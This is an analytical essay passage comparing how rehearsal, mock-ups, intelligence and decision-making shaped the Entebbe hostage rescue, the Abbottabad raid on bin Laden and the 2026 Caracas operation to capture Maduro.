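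The Israelis also built mock-ups of the airport, according to *Israel declassifies Entebbe raid documents on eve of 50th anniversary* (Rommen, 2026). They had the terminal's blueprints, but Weiss worried about relying on old plans, and a mock-up would repeat any error in them.

For the rehearsal, Netanyahu placed men playing Ugandan guards on the road to the terminal. In an interview published by the Hudson Institute, Iddo Netanyahu said the real guards turned out to be standing at exactly that spot. During the evening exercise, the Mercedes would not start, and a jeep had to push it. Netanyahu kept changing the plan between run-throughs as problems appeared and new information arrived.

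Omer Bar-Lev, who would lead a team in an armoured vehicle, thought the plan had many flaws and the exercise was "a joke". He objected, among other things, that each plane would take off as soon as its own men were aboard, so the last plane could be left alone under fire. That night fellow officers pressed him to warn his father, a government minister and former chief of staff. He set off, but turned back to base after the bonnet of his truck flew up over the windscreen.

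The pilots also worried that the Ugandans might have switched off the runway lights, which would force the first Hercules to land in darkness. The squadron's crews had a method of landing by radar but had never used it on a dark airfield. Joshua Shani, the squadron commander, assured Gur that they could do it. Gur asked for a demonstration, so Shani flew him to an airfield in Sinai and landed in the dark. According to Iddo Netanyahu, Gur did not know that Shani had already practised on the same runway in daylight. The demonstration was therefore weaker evidence than Gur thought, because the crew would have no such practice at Entebbe.

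### How the cabinet decided

After the Friday exercise, Gur told the unit that he would recommend the raid. The exercise and the landing had persuaded him as well as prepared the men, and people seeking approval have a reason to make a rehearsal easy. Shimon Peres, the defence minister and the raid's main advocate, had privately told Netanyahu of his own doubts. When Peres complained about the poor intelligence, Netanyahu replied, "Every operation is half blind," according to Peres's recollection, quoted in *Yoni's Last Days* on the Netanyahu family's website.

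The government papers that Israel released in June 2026 indicate that it pursued both talks and force, although the popular story is that it simply chose force. Rommen writes that Rabin's crisis team first ruled out negotiation, then authorised it as the deadline approached. Israel supported French-led talks with Amin while it prepared the raid, and appears to have chosen force only once the talks had stalled and the commanders had grown more confident. JNS's *Israel declassifies Entebbe files on 50th anniversary* (2026) describes the offer to negotiate as a way to buy time. It may have been both a delaying tactic and a real fallback, since ministers could not know on Thursday that they would have a workable plan by Saturday.

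Long before these papers came out, Maoz (1981), in *The Decision to Raid Entebbe*, tested a common belief that leaders stop choosing rationally under the stress of a crisis. Maoz compared how the Israelis decided, both as individuals and as a group, with the predictions of two models of choice. The analytic model, in which people weigh their options by the likely results, fitted better at both levels. Maoz concluded that standard procedures can improve decisions in a crisis if they are comprehensive and flexible, and that disagreement helps a group when its members share authority fairly evenly.

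The point about disagreement fits the contrast between Entebbe, where Gur, the chief of staff, was openly sceptical and demanded proof, and Son Tay, where Nixon's advisers kept their doubts from him. But Maoz examined only one decision, which turned out well, and careful deliberation cannot correct for evidence that makes a plan look better than it is. The cabinet's evidence included Gur's confidence, which he had gained from Shani's landing and from an exercise that some of the participants thought worthless.

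Ministers were still debating when the planes left Sinai on Saturday afternoon, and they gave final approval when the planes were over Ethiopia. Sending the force early gave them several more hours to decide, because they could still call it back.

### What the commandos already knew

The most useful information came from the passengers the hijackers had released. Amiram Levin, an Israeli officer, questioned some of them in Paris. They described where the remaining hostages were, how many there were and how the building was laid out. His report reached the unit on Friday night and was accurate as of Thursday morning.

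An agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, also flew a light aircraft from Kenya, pretended to have engine trouble and photographed the airport. He saw only a few dozen Ugandan soldiers around the old terminal. His photographs arrived as the Hercules planes were leaving for Sinai. Weiss told Ynet that he stopped the last plane on the runway and threw the packet inside. The commandos could study the photographs on the way, but it was too late to rehearse with them.

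Other knowledge dated from the years when Israel and Uganda were allies. An Israeli company had built the old terminal and kept the blueprints. Israeli officers had trained Ugandan forces until 1972. The Israeli air force had flown supplies into the country and knew something about the airport's fuel system. Betser, who had spent four months training Ugandan soldiers, told the planners that the soldiers were "scared of their own shadow" and had little reason to fight for the hijackers.

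Entebbe was a first attempt against a new target, but Israel's special forces had recent experience of hostage rescue. In 1972, soldiers disguised as mechanics stormed an airliner in Tel Aviv. The assault took ninety seconds, and one hostage died. Two years later, an attempt to rescue hostages from a school at Ma'alot ended with 22 children dead.

A last-minute replacement showed most clearly what general skill could do. One man in the leading team was too airsick on the flight to Sinai to continue, so Amos Goren, from the backup force, took his place. Goren had missed the team's drills. After take-off, Netanyahu sketched the terminal for him on a sick bag and Betser told him to stay close. Goren then slept, and a few hours later he shot the last hijacker in the hostages' hall. A trained commando had needed only a few minutes of briefing to do one of the most delicate jobs in the raid. But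 he was following men who had practised, so his case does not prove that a whole team could have managed without rehearsal.

### Ninety-nine minutes on the ground

The first Hercules landed unnoticed at 11:01 pm with its lights off, on a runway that was still lit. Paratroopers jumped out to place emergency lamps beside the runway. The Mercedes and the Land Rovers drove off at about 40 miles an hour with their headlights on. The old terminal was a mile away, a ninety-second drive.

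Just short of the old control tower, a Ugandan sentry raised his rifle. The men disagree about what happened next. Betser recognised the gesture from his time in Uganda as a routine challenge and thought they could drive past. Alex Davidi, who was in the same car, remembers the sentry firing first. Adam Coleman, also in the car, remembers Betser and Netanyahu giving the driver opposite orders, Netanyahu shooting at the sentry with a silenced pistol, and the sentry not firing back. Then someone in a Land Rover behind them fired a long, loud burst.

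If Betser is right, the commandos lost surprise by shooting at a sentry who was about to let them through, but if Davidi is right, they had already lost it. Coleman's account supports Betser's on who fired first, but it doesn't show whether the sentry would have stayed quiet once the cars had passed. The rehearsal had included guards in the right place but had not established how the officers would interpret a raised rifle.

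The driver accelerated and stopped about forty metres from the building. The men in the back of the Mercedes could not get out until those in the middle row had moved. Netanyahu had told everyone to walk to avoid alarming the guards, and about twenty men set off at a fast walk with Betser in front.

Betser stopped at the corner of the terminal. He told Ynet that a hijacker had come outside, and that he had fired at him, missed, and paused to change his magazine. Davidi called the delay unnecessary, and Yiftach Reicher, the unit's deputy commander, could see no target. Iddo Netanyahu says the whole assault halted because nobody could pass Betser while he was firing ahead. Yonatan Netanyahu shouted at Betser to go on and moved forward himself, and a bullet hit him in the chest. His radio operator thought a Ugandan soldier had fired it, while Correll blames a hijacker.

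SOFREP quotes Ronen Bergman, the journalist who edited the Ynet series, as saying that most of the unit's men agree with Iddo Netanyahu's version. According to SOFREP, the army's historians interviewed only Betser about the unit's part, so the army's early record is a weak check on that version. Most of the testimony about the halt contradicts Betser, although the men were describing a few seconds of darkness and gunfire forty years later.

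Whatever caused the delay, the others went round him. Amir Ofer reached the door first. A hijacker lying inside fired at him through the glass and missed, and Ofer killed him. The plan called for eight men to enter the hall together through two doors, but Ofer was at first the only soldier among more than a hundred people. Captain Amnon Peled came in behind him and shot the two German hijackers, who were aiming at Ofer's back. Goren and Betser followed through the same door, because Betser could not find the one assigned to his team. Goren killed the fourth hijacker. Betser thought the whole fight lasted less than a minute.

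In the next part of the building, Zussman found a corridor nobody had known about. Two people walked out of it with their hands half raised. Reisman hesitated to shoot, in case they were hostages, until he saw that one was holding a grenade. Reicher's men cleared the upper floor, where Ugandan soldiers had been sleeping. They killed about eleven and saw signs that at least sixty more had fled.

By then the other planes were arriving. Their vehicles blocked the road from a nearby military base, fired on the control tower and destroyed eight Ugandan fighter jets that might have chased the transports home. The last Hercules took off at 12:40 am.

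### How long the hijackers had

Navy Reads (2018) quotes McRaven calling Entebbe the "best example yet" of how his principles produce relative superiority. Surprise is one of those principles, and the commandos lost much of it before they reached the door. They succeeded because the hijackers still needed time to act on the warning.

To kill the hostages, the hijackers had to hear the shots, realise they meant a rescue, decide what to do and turn their guns on the people lying around them. The attackers had to get from the sentry to the hall before the hijackers could do this. Nobody timed it, but the distances suggest the attackers needed between half a minute and a minute. If the Ugandans had recognised the plane as it landed, the hijackers would also have had the time it took to unload the cars and the ninety seconds of the drive.

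The disguise helped even after it failed to get the convoy past the sentry. Correll writes that the hijackers were briefly confused because they could not tell why the Ugandans were shooting. Men in Ugandan uniforms seemed to be firing at other Ugandans, which might have been a quarrel or a mutiny. Reisman remembered that the approach was strangely quiet, with nobody firing from inside the terminal. Amin and his senior officers suspected a coup and stayed out of sight until they could tell who was winning.

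Even so, the margin was small. By the time Ofer arrived, one hijacker was lying in wait for him, and two others were about to shoot him from behind. They targeted the soldiers in their last seconds. If they had agreed beforehand to fire on the hostages at the first sound of an attack, dozens might have died because of Betser's pause. Luck also played a part, as Ofer counted seventeen bullets that missed him.

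Before they left, Netanyahu told the men that things would go wrong and that they should do whatever it took to reach the hostages quickly. They abandoned the rehearsed sequence within seconds of Betser's stop, without waiting for new orders.

### Spare doors, lamps and fuel

Two teams were assigned separate doors into the hall, so when Betser could not find his, the assault could still go ahead through Peled's. The planners had also prepared for a dark runway in several ways. The first crew could land by radar, or pose as a civilian flight in trouble and ask the tower for lights. The paratroopers had lamps to guide in the planes behind. An officer on the third Hercules told Ynet that the lamps were used almost at once, because the runway lights went out just before that plane touched down.

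Fuel was a bigger problem. After landing, each Hercules had enough for only another ninety minutes of flight. The fourth plane, which came to collect the hostages, therefore brought a pump and ten men to draw fuel from the airport's tanks. Ehud Barak, a former commander of the unit, had gone to Kenya to ask permission for the planes to refuel in Nairobi. The technicians were about to start pumping when word came that the planes could refuel there. Two Boeing 707s with civilian markings accompanied the force, one as a flying headquarters and the other as a hospital.

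None of this made the opening minutes safer. All 33 men of the assault force were in a single plane, whereas at Son Tay each group had its own helicopter and a plan for the loss of any one of them. Another thirty commandos were several minutes behind, too late to help hostages whose guards already knew an attack had begun. Israel also had no means of rescuing the force if gunfire disabled the planes. Reisman and his friends made their own fallback plan, using a map from a school atlas, to steal vehicles and drive to Kenya.

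Bar-Lev's objection about the last plane turned out to be sound. Near the end he was searching the empty Air France airliner for missing crew, while the last Hercules waited more than half a mile away and some of the other planes had already left. Explosives the Israelis had thrown on the runway to delay pursuit began to go off near his vehicle. A column of Ugandan vehicles then drove in through the airport gate. His men fired, and the vehicles stopped and turned off their lights. A more determined enemy might have trapped the last plane, and the plan included no good way to deal with that.

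### The hostages

Of the 106 hostages the hijackers had kept, 102 survived. Jean-Jacques Maimoni, Ida Borochovitch and Pasco Cohen died of wounds from the raid. Netanyahu was the only Israeli soldier killed, and a bullet paralysed a paratrooper, Surin Hershko. Correll counts seven hijackers and twenty Ugandan soldiers among the dead.

The fourth hostage to die was Dora Bloch, a woman in her seventies who was not at the airport during the raid. On Friday, a day after Levin's witnesses left Entebbe, she had choked on her food and gone to hospital in Kampala, where Amin's men murdered her after the raid. The rush left the commandos little time to practice, but it also meant that their information was only two and a half days old, and only Bloch had moved in that time. At Son Tay, the prisoners had been gone for four months when the helicopters arrived.

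## Abbottabad, 2011: a mock-up with the wrong walls

The Americans who raided Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad had up to three weeks to practise on full-size copies of it, whereas the Israelis at Entebbe had about a day. The Americans still lost one of their two assault helicopters on arrival, during a manoeuvre the crews had practised.

In August 2010, CIA officers told their director, Leon Panetta, that they had followed one of bin Laden's former couriers to a compound in Abbottabad, the Pakistani city that houses the national military academy. *Slaying the Dragon* (Horn and Balasevicius, 2012), a study for Canada's special forces, describes a three-storey house behind walls 12 to 18 feet high, on a plot eight times larger than its neighbours'. The residents had no telephone or internet connection and burned their rubbish, and one man paced the yard but never left the compound.

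Early in 2011 the CIA consulted McRaven, by then a vice-admiral and head of Joint Special Operations Command, which ran the most sensitive American raids. In CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, he recalled telling the agency there was "nothing tactically challenging" about the compound. His forces were raiding ten or twelve targets a night in Afghanistan. In CBS News' *Retired Admiral Bill McRaven and Michael Morell on the Raid*, he said that large helicopters usually landed the men out of earshot, and they walked the last ten to fifteen kilometres.

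Walking into Abbottabad would not work, because people might see the men and they would arrive tired. The planners also dropped a tunnel, because standing water nearby suggested that the ground was waterlogged. They decided to fly straight to the house and lower the men on ropes. The raiders had done the work inside a house hundreds of times, but they had much less experience of arriving this way.

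### Three weeks to practise

When President Obama asked whether the raid was possible, McRaven said he could not tell until the men had rehearsed it, and asked for three weeks. He chose a squadron of SEAL Team Six, the Navy's elite raiding unit, partly because it had just come home on leave and nobody would notice its absence. The men thought he had recalled them for an exercise until a CIA officer handed out secrecy forms and another began describing the evidence about bin Laden. They started practising on the CIA's mock-up that day.

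The two main rehearsal sites were in North Carolina and the Nevada desert. According to a history page from Nellis Air Force Base, the planners chose the Nevada site because its elevation and ground resembled Abbottabad's. McRaven told CTC Sentinel that practice went on for three weeks, but he told CBS News that the men spent about two days on the first mock-up, in North Carolina, before moving west. The planners wrote almost nothing down, and CTC Sentinel warns that memories of the sequence may be unreliable. The three weeks probably covered everything from the first briefing to the last rehearsal, and only a few of the run-throughs were full-dress.

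Government mapmakers built three-dimensional models of the house, and simulators for the pilots to practise the flight. They also gave the planners a timetable of activity in the compound and an estimate of how many men, women and children lived there.

Senior officers came to judge the plan. The Christian Science Monitor's *'No Easy Day'* summarises the account of Matt Bissonnette, one of the SEALs. The raiders walked through the operation around a model on a hangar floor while a narrator read from a script for an hour and a half. Most of the questions were about the few men and a dog who would stay outside to catch anyone who ran and to deal with the police if the raid took too long. Someone asked whether the mission was to kill bin Laden, and a government lawyer said the SEALs must detain him if he posed no threat. Horn and Balasevicius describe a briefing on 21 April, possibly the same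 one, at which the SEALs' commander and the pilots took questions for about an hour.

Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also watched a full-dress rehearsal. It went well, and McRaven told Obama that the force could carry out the raid.

McRaven had also decided in advance what he would do if things went wrong. The helicopters would turn back if the Pakistanis discovered them at the border, or a quarter or half of the way to Abbottabad. Beyond halfway he would have to judge whether they still had time, and after three-quarters they would keep going. He had also planned for the loss of a helicopter, and he told CTC Sentinel that on the night he "just had to give the order".

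### How the helicopter came down

McRaven delayed the raid by a day because of fog and heat. On the night of Sunday 1 May, two Black Hawks left Jalalabad in Afghanistan with 23 SEALs, an interpreter and a dog. The first helicopter was to hover over the yard while its men slid down ropes. The second was to put men on the roof, so the SEALs could clear the house from the top and bottom at once.

A helicopter stays up by pushing air down. If it sinks steeply into that air, some of the air curls round the tips of the blades and passes through the rotor again. The blades then produce less lift, so the helicopter sinks faster, and adding power may only strengthen the circulation. Pilots call this settling with power, or vortex ring state. They can usually escape by flying forwards or sideways into undisturbed air, but that takes height and room. *On Air Vortexes* (Eclectic Mind, 2011), written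 by a helicopter pilot, points out that a crew surrounded by high walls doesn't have the room. The crew at Abbottabad was also within a few dozen feet of the ground.

The Black Hawks had very little lift to spare. The Army had modified them to make them quieter and harder to detect by radar, which added weight. Defense One's *What caused the helicopter crash in bin Laden raid?* (2011) reports that the aircraft was probably at its maximum weight. According to a press account quoted in emptywheel's *Did the Administration’s Own Propensity for Leaks Crash the SEAL’s Blackhawk?* (2011), the planners had calculated the load "to the ounce" and allowed for the weather, but the night was hotter than expected. Rotors produce less lift in warm air because it is thinner, and Abbottabad's altitude of about 4,000 feet reduced the lift further.

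The solid outer wall at Abbottabad made the problem worse by sending air from the rotor back up into the blades. The mock-ups had a chain-link fence in its place, which let the air escape.

The first Black Hawk began to drop as the pilot tried to hover. Its tail struck the wall, breaking off the tail rotor, the small propeller that stops a helicopter's body from spinning. According to *The Last Days of Osama bin Laden*, by the journalist Peter Bergen in Time, the pilot drove the nose into the yard's soil to keep the aircraft from rolling over. It came to rest tilted against the wall, and nobody aboard was seriously hurt.

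### How much the wall mattered

The evidence for the fence is good. Mullen recalled watching the teams train in Nevada on a mock-up with a fence where the real compound had twelve-foot walls, according to AVweb, an aviation news site. A SEAL Team Six source told Sean Naylor, who wrote *Relentless Strike*, that the North Carolina mock-up also had a fence. In a passage SOFREP quotes, the source said the air "bled through that chain link fence" in practice but came back off the real walls. Officials were already blaming settling with power in the weeks after the raid. The Press Herald reports that Adam Smith, a congressman whom McRaven had briefed, did not believe there had been a mechanical failure.

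How much the wall contributed is less certain. Bergen wrote in Time that the solid walls "likely" made the helicopter less stable, but in a passage quoted in AVweb's *Bin Laden Mission* he called the mismatch "the biggest problem". In *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*, the historian Barbara Perry draws on interviews released in 2026 and blames the heat, the one thing she says the rehearsals could not reproduce. SOFREP suggests that the pilot may have approached with the wind behind him, which makes settling more likely. AVweb's *Bin Laden Raid* reports another theory, that the pilot flew into the wall because an anti-radar coating on the windscreen made it hard to see.

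Chuck Pfarrer, a former SEAL, rejects the usual story, claiming that the men landed on the roof as planned and killed bin Laden within ninety seconds. McRaven, Morell and Bissonnette all contradict him.

The first three explanations are compatible. Weight and heat could have left the crew with a small reserve of lift, and the wall or the wind could have used it up. Nobody without the flight data can say how much each contributed. The planners had allowed for the heat when they planned the load and had waited a day partly because of it, but no account suggests that anyone considered how a solid wall would affect the airflow.

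*Here's what went wrong and why*, a column in the Terrace Standard, called it astounding that nobody had noticed the problem with the fence, though it was easier to notice after the crash. The mock-ups were built in a hurry, mainly so that the assault teams could learn the compound's layout, and a fence in the right place was as good as a wall for that. Only the pilots needed the wall to be solid. The planners did understand that the air mattered to the pilots, because they had looked for a site at the right elevation. Secrecy may also have contributed, because Obama limited the planning to people with a specific job to do, which left fewer pilots and engineers who might have looked at the fence and objected.

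A rehearsal tests a plan only against the features that the mock-up copies. The Abbottabad mock-up had a fence in place of the compound's solid walls, so the rehearsals left a danger undiscovered, and each successful hover gave everyone more confidence in a manoeuvre they had not tested under the real conditions. Engineers who train robots in simulation call a similar problem the sim-to-real gap. The Son Tay raiders had also practised without solid walls, but they planned to abandon the helicopter that landed inside, whereas the Abbottabad raiders needed theirs to fly home.

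### Entering from the ground

The planners had worried that someone inside might fire a rocket at the helicopter while it hovered level with the third floor. According to McRaven, the pilot had promised that unless he was "dead at the controls" he would get the aircraft down in the part of the compound they called the animal pen. He kept this promise, although the air rather than a rocket brought him down. As with Plan Green at Son Tay, a response prepared for one emergency worked for another. Mullen thought that the pilot "literally saved the mission".

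The second pilot saw the first helicopter go down, gave up on the roof and landed outside the compound. Both teams then had to blast through doors and walls, three or four walls by Panetta's count. McRaven told Panetta the men were ready for this, and told CBS News they had rehearsed a plan B, C and D. For about a minute, the people following the raid from Washington and elsewhere did not know whether the first helicopter's crew and passengers had survived, according to NPR's *Killing Bin Laden 'Like Mowing The Lawn,' Defense Official Tells Journalist*.

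The SEALs' general skill mattered as much as their rehearsals here. The squadron had years of practice at breaking into buildings at night, and the NPR story takes its title from an official who compared such raids to mowing the lawn. The hover, which they had rehearsed for weeks at most, failed, but they had been storming houses since 2001 and managed this one even though they had to start from the wrong places.

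The SEALs lost the speed and surprise that the roof landing would have given them. They took about fifteen minutes to reach bin Laden on the third floor, whereas McRaven had found that most successful raids gained relative superiority within five. Before the raid, he had mainly feared that the house was rigged with explosives or that bin Laden slept in a suicide vest. CIA analysts had concluded that the house was not rigged, and McRaven accepted their judgement. If they had been wrong, bin Laden would have had about fifteen minutes to set off the explosives, and practice on the mock-up would not have saved the men inside.

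The defenders were also few and poorly prepared. The SEALs killed a woman and four men: the courier, his brother, bin Laden's son Khalid and bin Laden. Horn and Balasevicius write that the courier died as he tried to shoot, but Bergen thinks he probably didn't fire, because investigators found no spent cartridges from his rifle. An alert guard with a machine gun could have made the crash much worse.

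### The helicopters in the riverbed

McRaven's first proposal to Obama was to take "a couple of helicopters" to the compound and back. The advisers then discussed what would happen if Pakistani troops surrounded it. McRaven considered having the SEALs stay inside while Washington negotiated, perhaps using bin Laden as a bargaining chip. He told CTC Sentinel that Obama rejected this plan and wanted the men to be able to "fight our way out". Horn and Balasevicius describe staying inside as the final plan, but they also report that the president's biggest concern was "if I send them in can I get them out?"

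According to Nicholas Schmidle's reconstruction in The New Yorker, this concern led to a last-minute decision to send four Chinooks, much larger helicopters. Two waited on the Afghan side of the border with 25 more SEALs. The other two landed in a dry riverbed in an empty Pakistani valley, about two-thirds of the way to Abbottabad. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, kept reminding the others that something always goes wrong. He had been in the White House Situation Room when a mission to rescue hostages from Iran failed in 1980.

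Mullen credits Obama with insisting on a backup helicopter, but McRaven says he had always had a force ready to pull the SEALs out, and a spare helicopter because "we had thought that we might lose" one. Both may be right, since McRaven could have planned a reserve from the start and Obama could have had it enlarged and part of it brought into Pakistan.

The planners had added the Chinooks in case the SEALs had to fight the Pakistani army, but the SEALs ended up needing one because a Black Hawk crashed. Each Black Hawk had carried about a dozen passengers and could take almost no more weight. The remaining Black Hawk could not have taken everyone home, and a replacement from Jalalabad would have taken about ninety minutes to arrive. With a Chinook already in Pakistan, the SEALs could destroy the wreck and leave soon after they had finished.

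### Even odds that bin Laden was there

The plan's main premise was that the man in the yard was bin Laden, but the CIA had no photograph of his face and no witness who had seen him inside. Morell, the agency's deputy director, put the chance at 60 per cent. McRaven thought it was at least that high. John Brennan, Obama's homeland security adviser, was "very confident". Forces News' *Navy SEALs surprise bin Laden's son Khalid* gives the CIA's range as 60 to 80 per cent, while Schroden quotes a White House aide who remembered estimates from 40 to 80.

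The CIA ran two reviews to challenge its own conclusion. In one, the analysts on the case looked for other explanations, such as a drug dealer in hiding. In the other, four outsiders examined the evidence and agreed that bin Laden was probably there, but with less confidence. Obama then asked Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, for a third review. Leiter put the chance at 40 to 60 per cent. McRaven remembers hearing the lower figure and thinking the mission was off.

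*Getting bin Laden* (Small Wars Journal, 2011) quotes a passage in which Obama told the SEALs after the raid that he had "fifty-fifty confidence" that bin Laden was there, but complete confidence in them. On those figures, the chance of success was about one half, about the same as at Son Tay. Unlike Nixon, though, Obama heard the doubts before he decided.

McRaven said that bin Laden's presence hardly affected the tactics, since the SEALs would search the house the same way whoever was in it. But it did affect the choice between raiding the compound and bombing it. A raid would at least show who lived there, while bombing might have killed bin Laden without leaving any proof. Mullen argued that al-Qaeda could then have denied his death forever.

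Obama also made the raid a covert action under the CIA, so that if the SEALs found nobody and left unnoticed, the government could deny that it had happened. The helicopter crash made denial impossible. If bin Laden had not been there, the United States would have had to explain a wrecked American helicopter in Pakistan. Losing a helicopter and not finding bin Laden would each have made the other much more damaging, but the planners had treated them as separate risks.

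Waiting for better evidence was also risky. Panetta told Obama that the CIA had probably learned all it could in the near term. The raiders wanted a dark night, and McRaven thought that if they missed the first half of May, the summer heat would ground the modified helicopters for four months. In that time the secret might leak or bin Laden might move, as the prisoners at Son Tay had.

Joe Biden, the vice-president, advised against the raid. *The Decision in Favor of Operation Neptune Spear*, an article in a journal on political risk, concludes that Obama's decision was "not easy, or even prudent", although it succeeded. Finding bin Laden in the house does not refute that judgement, because if the estimate of even odds was right, he would have been there about half the time. The decision is easier to defend on the grounds that Obama knew the odds and thought the possible result was worth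 the risk.

### McRaven puts his theory into practice

In a 2021 article in the Journal of Strategic Studies, James Wirtz, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, studied how the thesis McRaven wrote there influenced the raid. The school's *10 Years Later … McRaven, Operation Neptune Spear, and the Role of NPS* reports that Wirtz found McRaven's historical analysis evident in the operation. McRaven told CTC Sentinel that he had gone back to the thesis while planning alone, and had rejected parachutes and trucks because they would complicate the plan. He also limited the time on the ground to thirty minutes, because in the raids he had studied the enemy usually began to recover after that.

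Horn and Balasevicius compare the raid with McRaven's principles and conclude that "simplicity was sought, maintained and achieved." They credit the raid with innovation for its modified Black Hawks, but the modifications also made the helicopters heavier and harder to hover. Naylor's sources claim that the senior enlisted man in SEAL Team Six urged McRaven to plan other ways in. They also claim that two days before the raid, the commander of the Army's helicopter regiment asked him to use ordinary Chinooks, which could hide from radar behind the hills. McRaven denies the story about the Chinooks, and SOFREP warns that some of these sources had old grudges against him. If the sources are right about the radar, McRaven had a simpler but noisier aircraft available.

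The raid also fits the theory less well than it seems to, because the theory concerns the weaker side and the SEALs heavily outnumbered the men they were fighting inside the compound. The stronger enemy was outside, with a police station about a mile away and an infantry battalion three or four miles away. The helicopters also had to fly 162 miles each way. Most of the area of vulnerability therefore lay in the flights and in the time before the Pakistanis reacted. Even this is disputed, since Seymour Hersh claims in *The Killing of Osama bin Laden*, published in the London Review of Books, that Pakistan's generals knew about the raid in advance. The White House denies this.

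McRaven broke his own time limit. About twenty-five minutes after the landing, the SEALs' commander reported a large store of documents and computers on the second floor, and McRaven let the men keep collecting them despite his own principle of purpose. By his count they stayed for 48 minutes, although Schroden gives 38. By then the Pakistanis had learned that a helicopter was down and were starting to respond. On the way back, the helicopters had to land in Pakistan for nineteen minutes to refuel. Some local people came over to ask what the men were doing, and the crew told them it was an exercise. The locals stayed to watch until the refueling was finished.

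## Caracas, 2026: months of practice on a replica

On 3 January 2026, American aircraft bombed parts of the Venezuelan army in Caracas, whereas the Abbottabad raiders had tried to avoid the Pakistani army. Operation Absolute Resolve aimed to seize Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and his wife, Cilia Flores, and take them to New York for trial. The US Justice Department had indicted Maduro in 2020 on drug-trafficking charges, which he denies. He was staying inside Fort Tiuna, the country's most important military base.

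General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the official account later that day. According to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) of the briefing, President Trump gave the final order at 11:46 pm Caracas time, and more than 150 aircraft launched from 20 bases on land and sea. The helicopters crossed the water at 100 feet, carrying FBI agents and soldiers of Delta Force, the Army's counterpart to SEAL Team Six. They reached the compound at 2:01 am and were back over the sea with both prisoners at 4:29, less than five hours after the order.

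Seven Americans suffered gunshot or shrapnel wounds, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic, and none died. Venezuela's defence ministry put the dead at 83 in a revised toll on 16 January, down from an earlier official figure of 100. Vanguard's *US strike against Maduro killed 47 Venezuelan soldiers* (2026) reports that the 83 included 47 Venezuelan soldiers and 32 Cuban soldiers, some of the Cubans from Maduro's protection team. The remaining four match the highest number of civilian deaths given in Airwars' *U.S. Military Command That Attacked Venezuela Gutted Its Civilian Harm Team*.

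### The house in Kentucky

A CIA team entered Venezuela in August 2025 and stayed for months without embassy protection. DT Next's *Inside 'Operation Absolute Resolve,' the US effort to capture Maduro*, a syndicated New York Times account, reports that the team worked out Maduro's daily routines with the help of stealth drones and a source close to him. In Kentucky, Joint Special Operations Command, which McRaven had led in 2011, built a full-scale model of Maduro's compound. Delta Force rehearsed the capture there and practised blowing through steel doors faster and faster.

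The soldiers also had blowtorches in case Maduro locked himself in his steel safe room. Trump said they could have got through its door in about 47 seconds "on average", which suggests that someone had timed repeated attempts. He called the replica "identical" to the real house but gave few details. In 2011, the planners had used a chain-link fence in their replica where the real compound had a wall, and had missed the danger of doing so.

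Caine said that his forces rehearse "not to get it right, but to ensure that we cannot get it wrong". He did not say how often they had rehearsed this raid or how many of the rehearsals involved the whole force. A full rehearsal with 150 aircraft would have been very hard to hide, so the force probably practiced mostly in parts, as the Son Tay raiders had. The helicopter crews came from the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, which had flown what the Pentagon called training missions near the Venezuelan coast during the autumn.

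The force was ready by early December, and Trump authorised the raid as early as 25 December. The commanders then waited for the weather to clear. Maduro was moving between six and eight places, and the Americans sometimes learned only late in the evening where he would spend the night. Since Delta had trained to attack one particular compound, the planners wanted confirmation that he was there before they sent the helicopters.

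The Son Tay and Abbottabad raiders had set off without confirmation that the people they sought were there. *Mock house, CIA source and Special Forces* (2026), a Reuters account published in Dawn, reports that the CIA had a source ready to pinpoint Maduro's position during the Caracas raid. The planners could therefore check on the night whether he was where their plan required him to be. Officials allowed some aircraft to take off about six hours before Trump's final order and spent those hours monitoring the weather and Maduro. As at Entebbe, the force could start moving before its leaders had committed to the raid.

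### Fifteen rounds in the cockpit

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the briefing that the raid had been "flawlessly executed". Caine said gunfire had hit one helicopter, which could still fly. Later accounts describe a much narrower escape.

The helicopter was the leading Chinook, flown by Chief Warrant Officer Eric Slover, who had also planned the helicopter mission. Five days after the raid, The Irish Times' *Details emerge of how ‘perfectly executed’ Maduro raid nearly went wrong* (2026) reported that bullets had hit him three times in the leg. According to his Medal of Honor citation, quoted by HeliOps, several machine guns opened fire at close range as he touched down. Fifteen armour-piercing rounds entered the cockpit, and four hit his leg. He held the Chinook in the line of fire until the soldiers were out, then turned it so that his door gunner could shoot at the machine guns.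 Lopez (2026), in *Two American heroes awarded Medal of Honor during State of the Union*, adds that Slover then told his co-pilot, who was also wounded, to take over.

The accounts differ on some details. Trump said that the bullets hit Slover as he was preparing to land, but according to the citation he was already on the ground. In an earlier speech, which Navy Times (2026) reported, Trump said that the machine gunners had survived the bombing and that American snipers had killed them. The citation credits the door gunner. The snipers and the door gunner may both have fired, and a medal citation is not a reliable guide to how credit should be divided.

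The plan relied on the bombing to protect the helicopters as they landed, but practice in Kentucky could not show whether the bombs would disable every gun near the landing zone. Some guns survived, and the mission then depended on a pilot who stayed where he was despite a shattered leg, the kind of courage McRaven counted among the moral factors. It also depended on redundancy, since a Chinook has two pilots. But the same burst wounded both of them, and a few more rounds could have left a helicopter full of soldiers with nobody to fly it.

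The other crews might have carried on after a crash, as the SEALs did at Abbottabad. Caine was less confident, and told the briefing that the failure of any one component would have endangered the whole mission. He said this with pride, but it is a weakness by McRaven's standard of simplicity, although most of the complexity was in the air plan, as at Son Tay.

### The warning Maduro dismissed

Caine said that the force had "maintained totally the element of surprise" as it came over the last hills before Caracas. Trump had already told the same audience that the Venezuelans "were waiting for us". An American fleet had been gathering in the Caribbean since late August, so Maduro's government almost certainly knew that an attack was possible, but it did not know which night it would come. McRaven also considered timing the main thing to hide.

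The planners wanted to strike during the holidays because many Venezuelan soldiers would be on leave. Reports published in September 2026 suggest that the planners nearly lost this advantage. Morales (2026), in *Nicolás Maduro Allegedly Dismissed Warning of U.S. Operation to Capture Him*, describes an intelligence report obtained by the news site Infobae. According to the document, the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, warned Maduro on 28 December that the Americans were planning to capture him. eju.tv's *Un informe de inteligencia revela que Nicolás Maduro ignoró una alerta militar* (2026) adds that Padrino proposed suspending Christmas leave and raising readiness across the country, and that Maduro refused.

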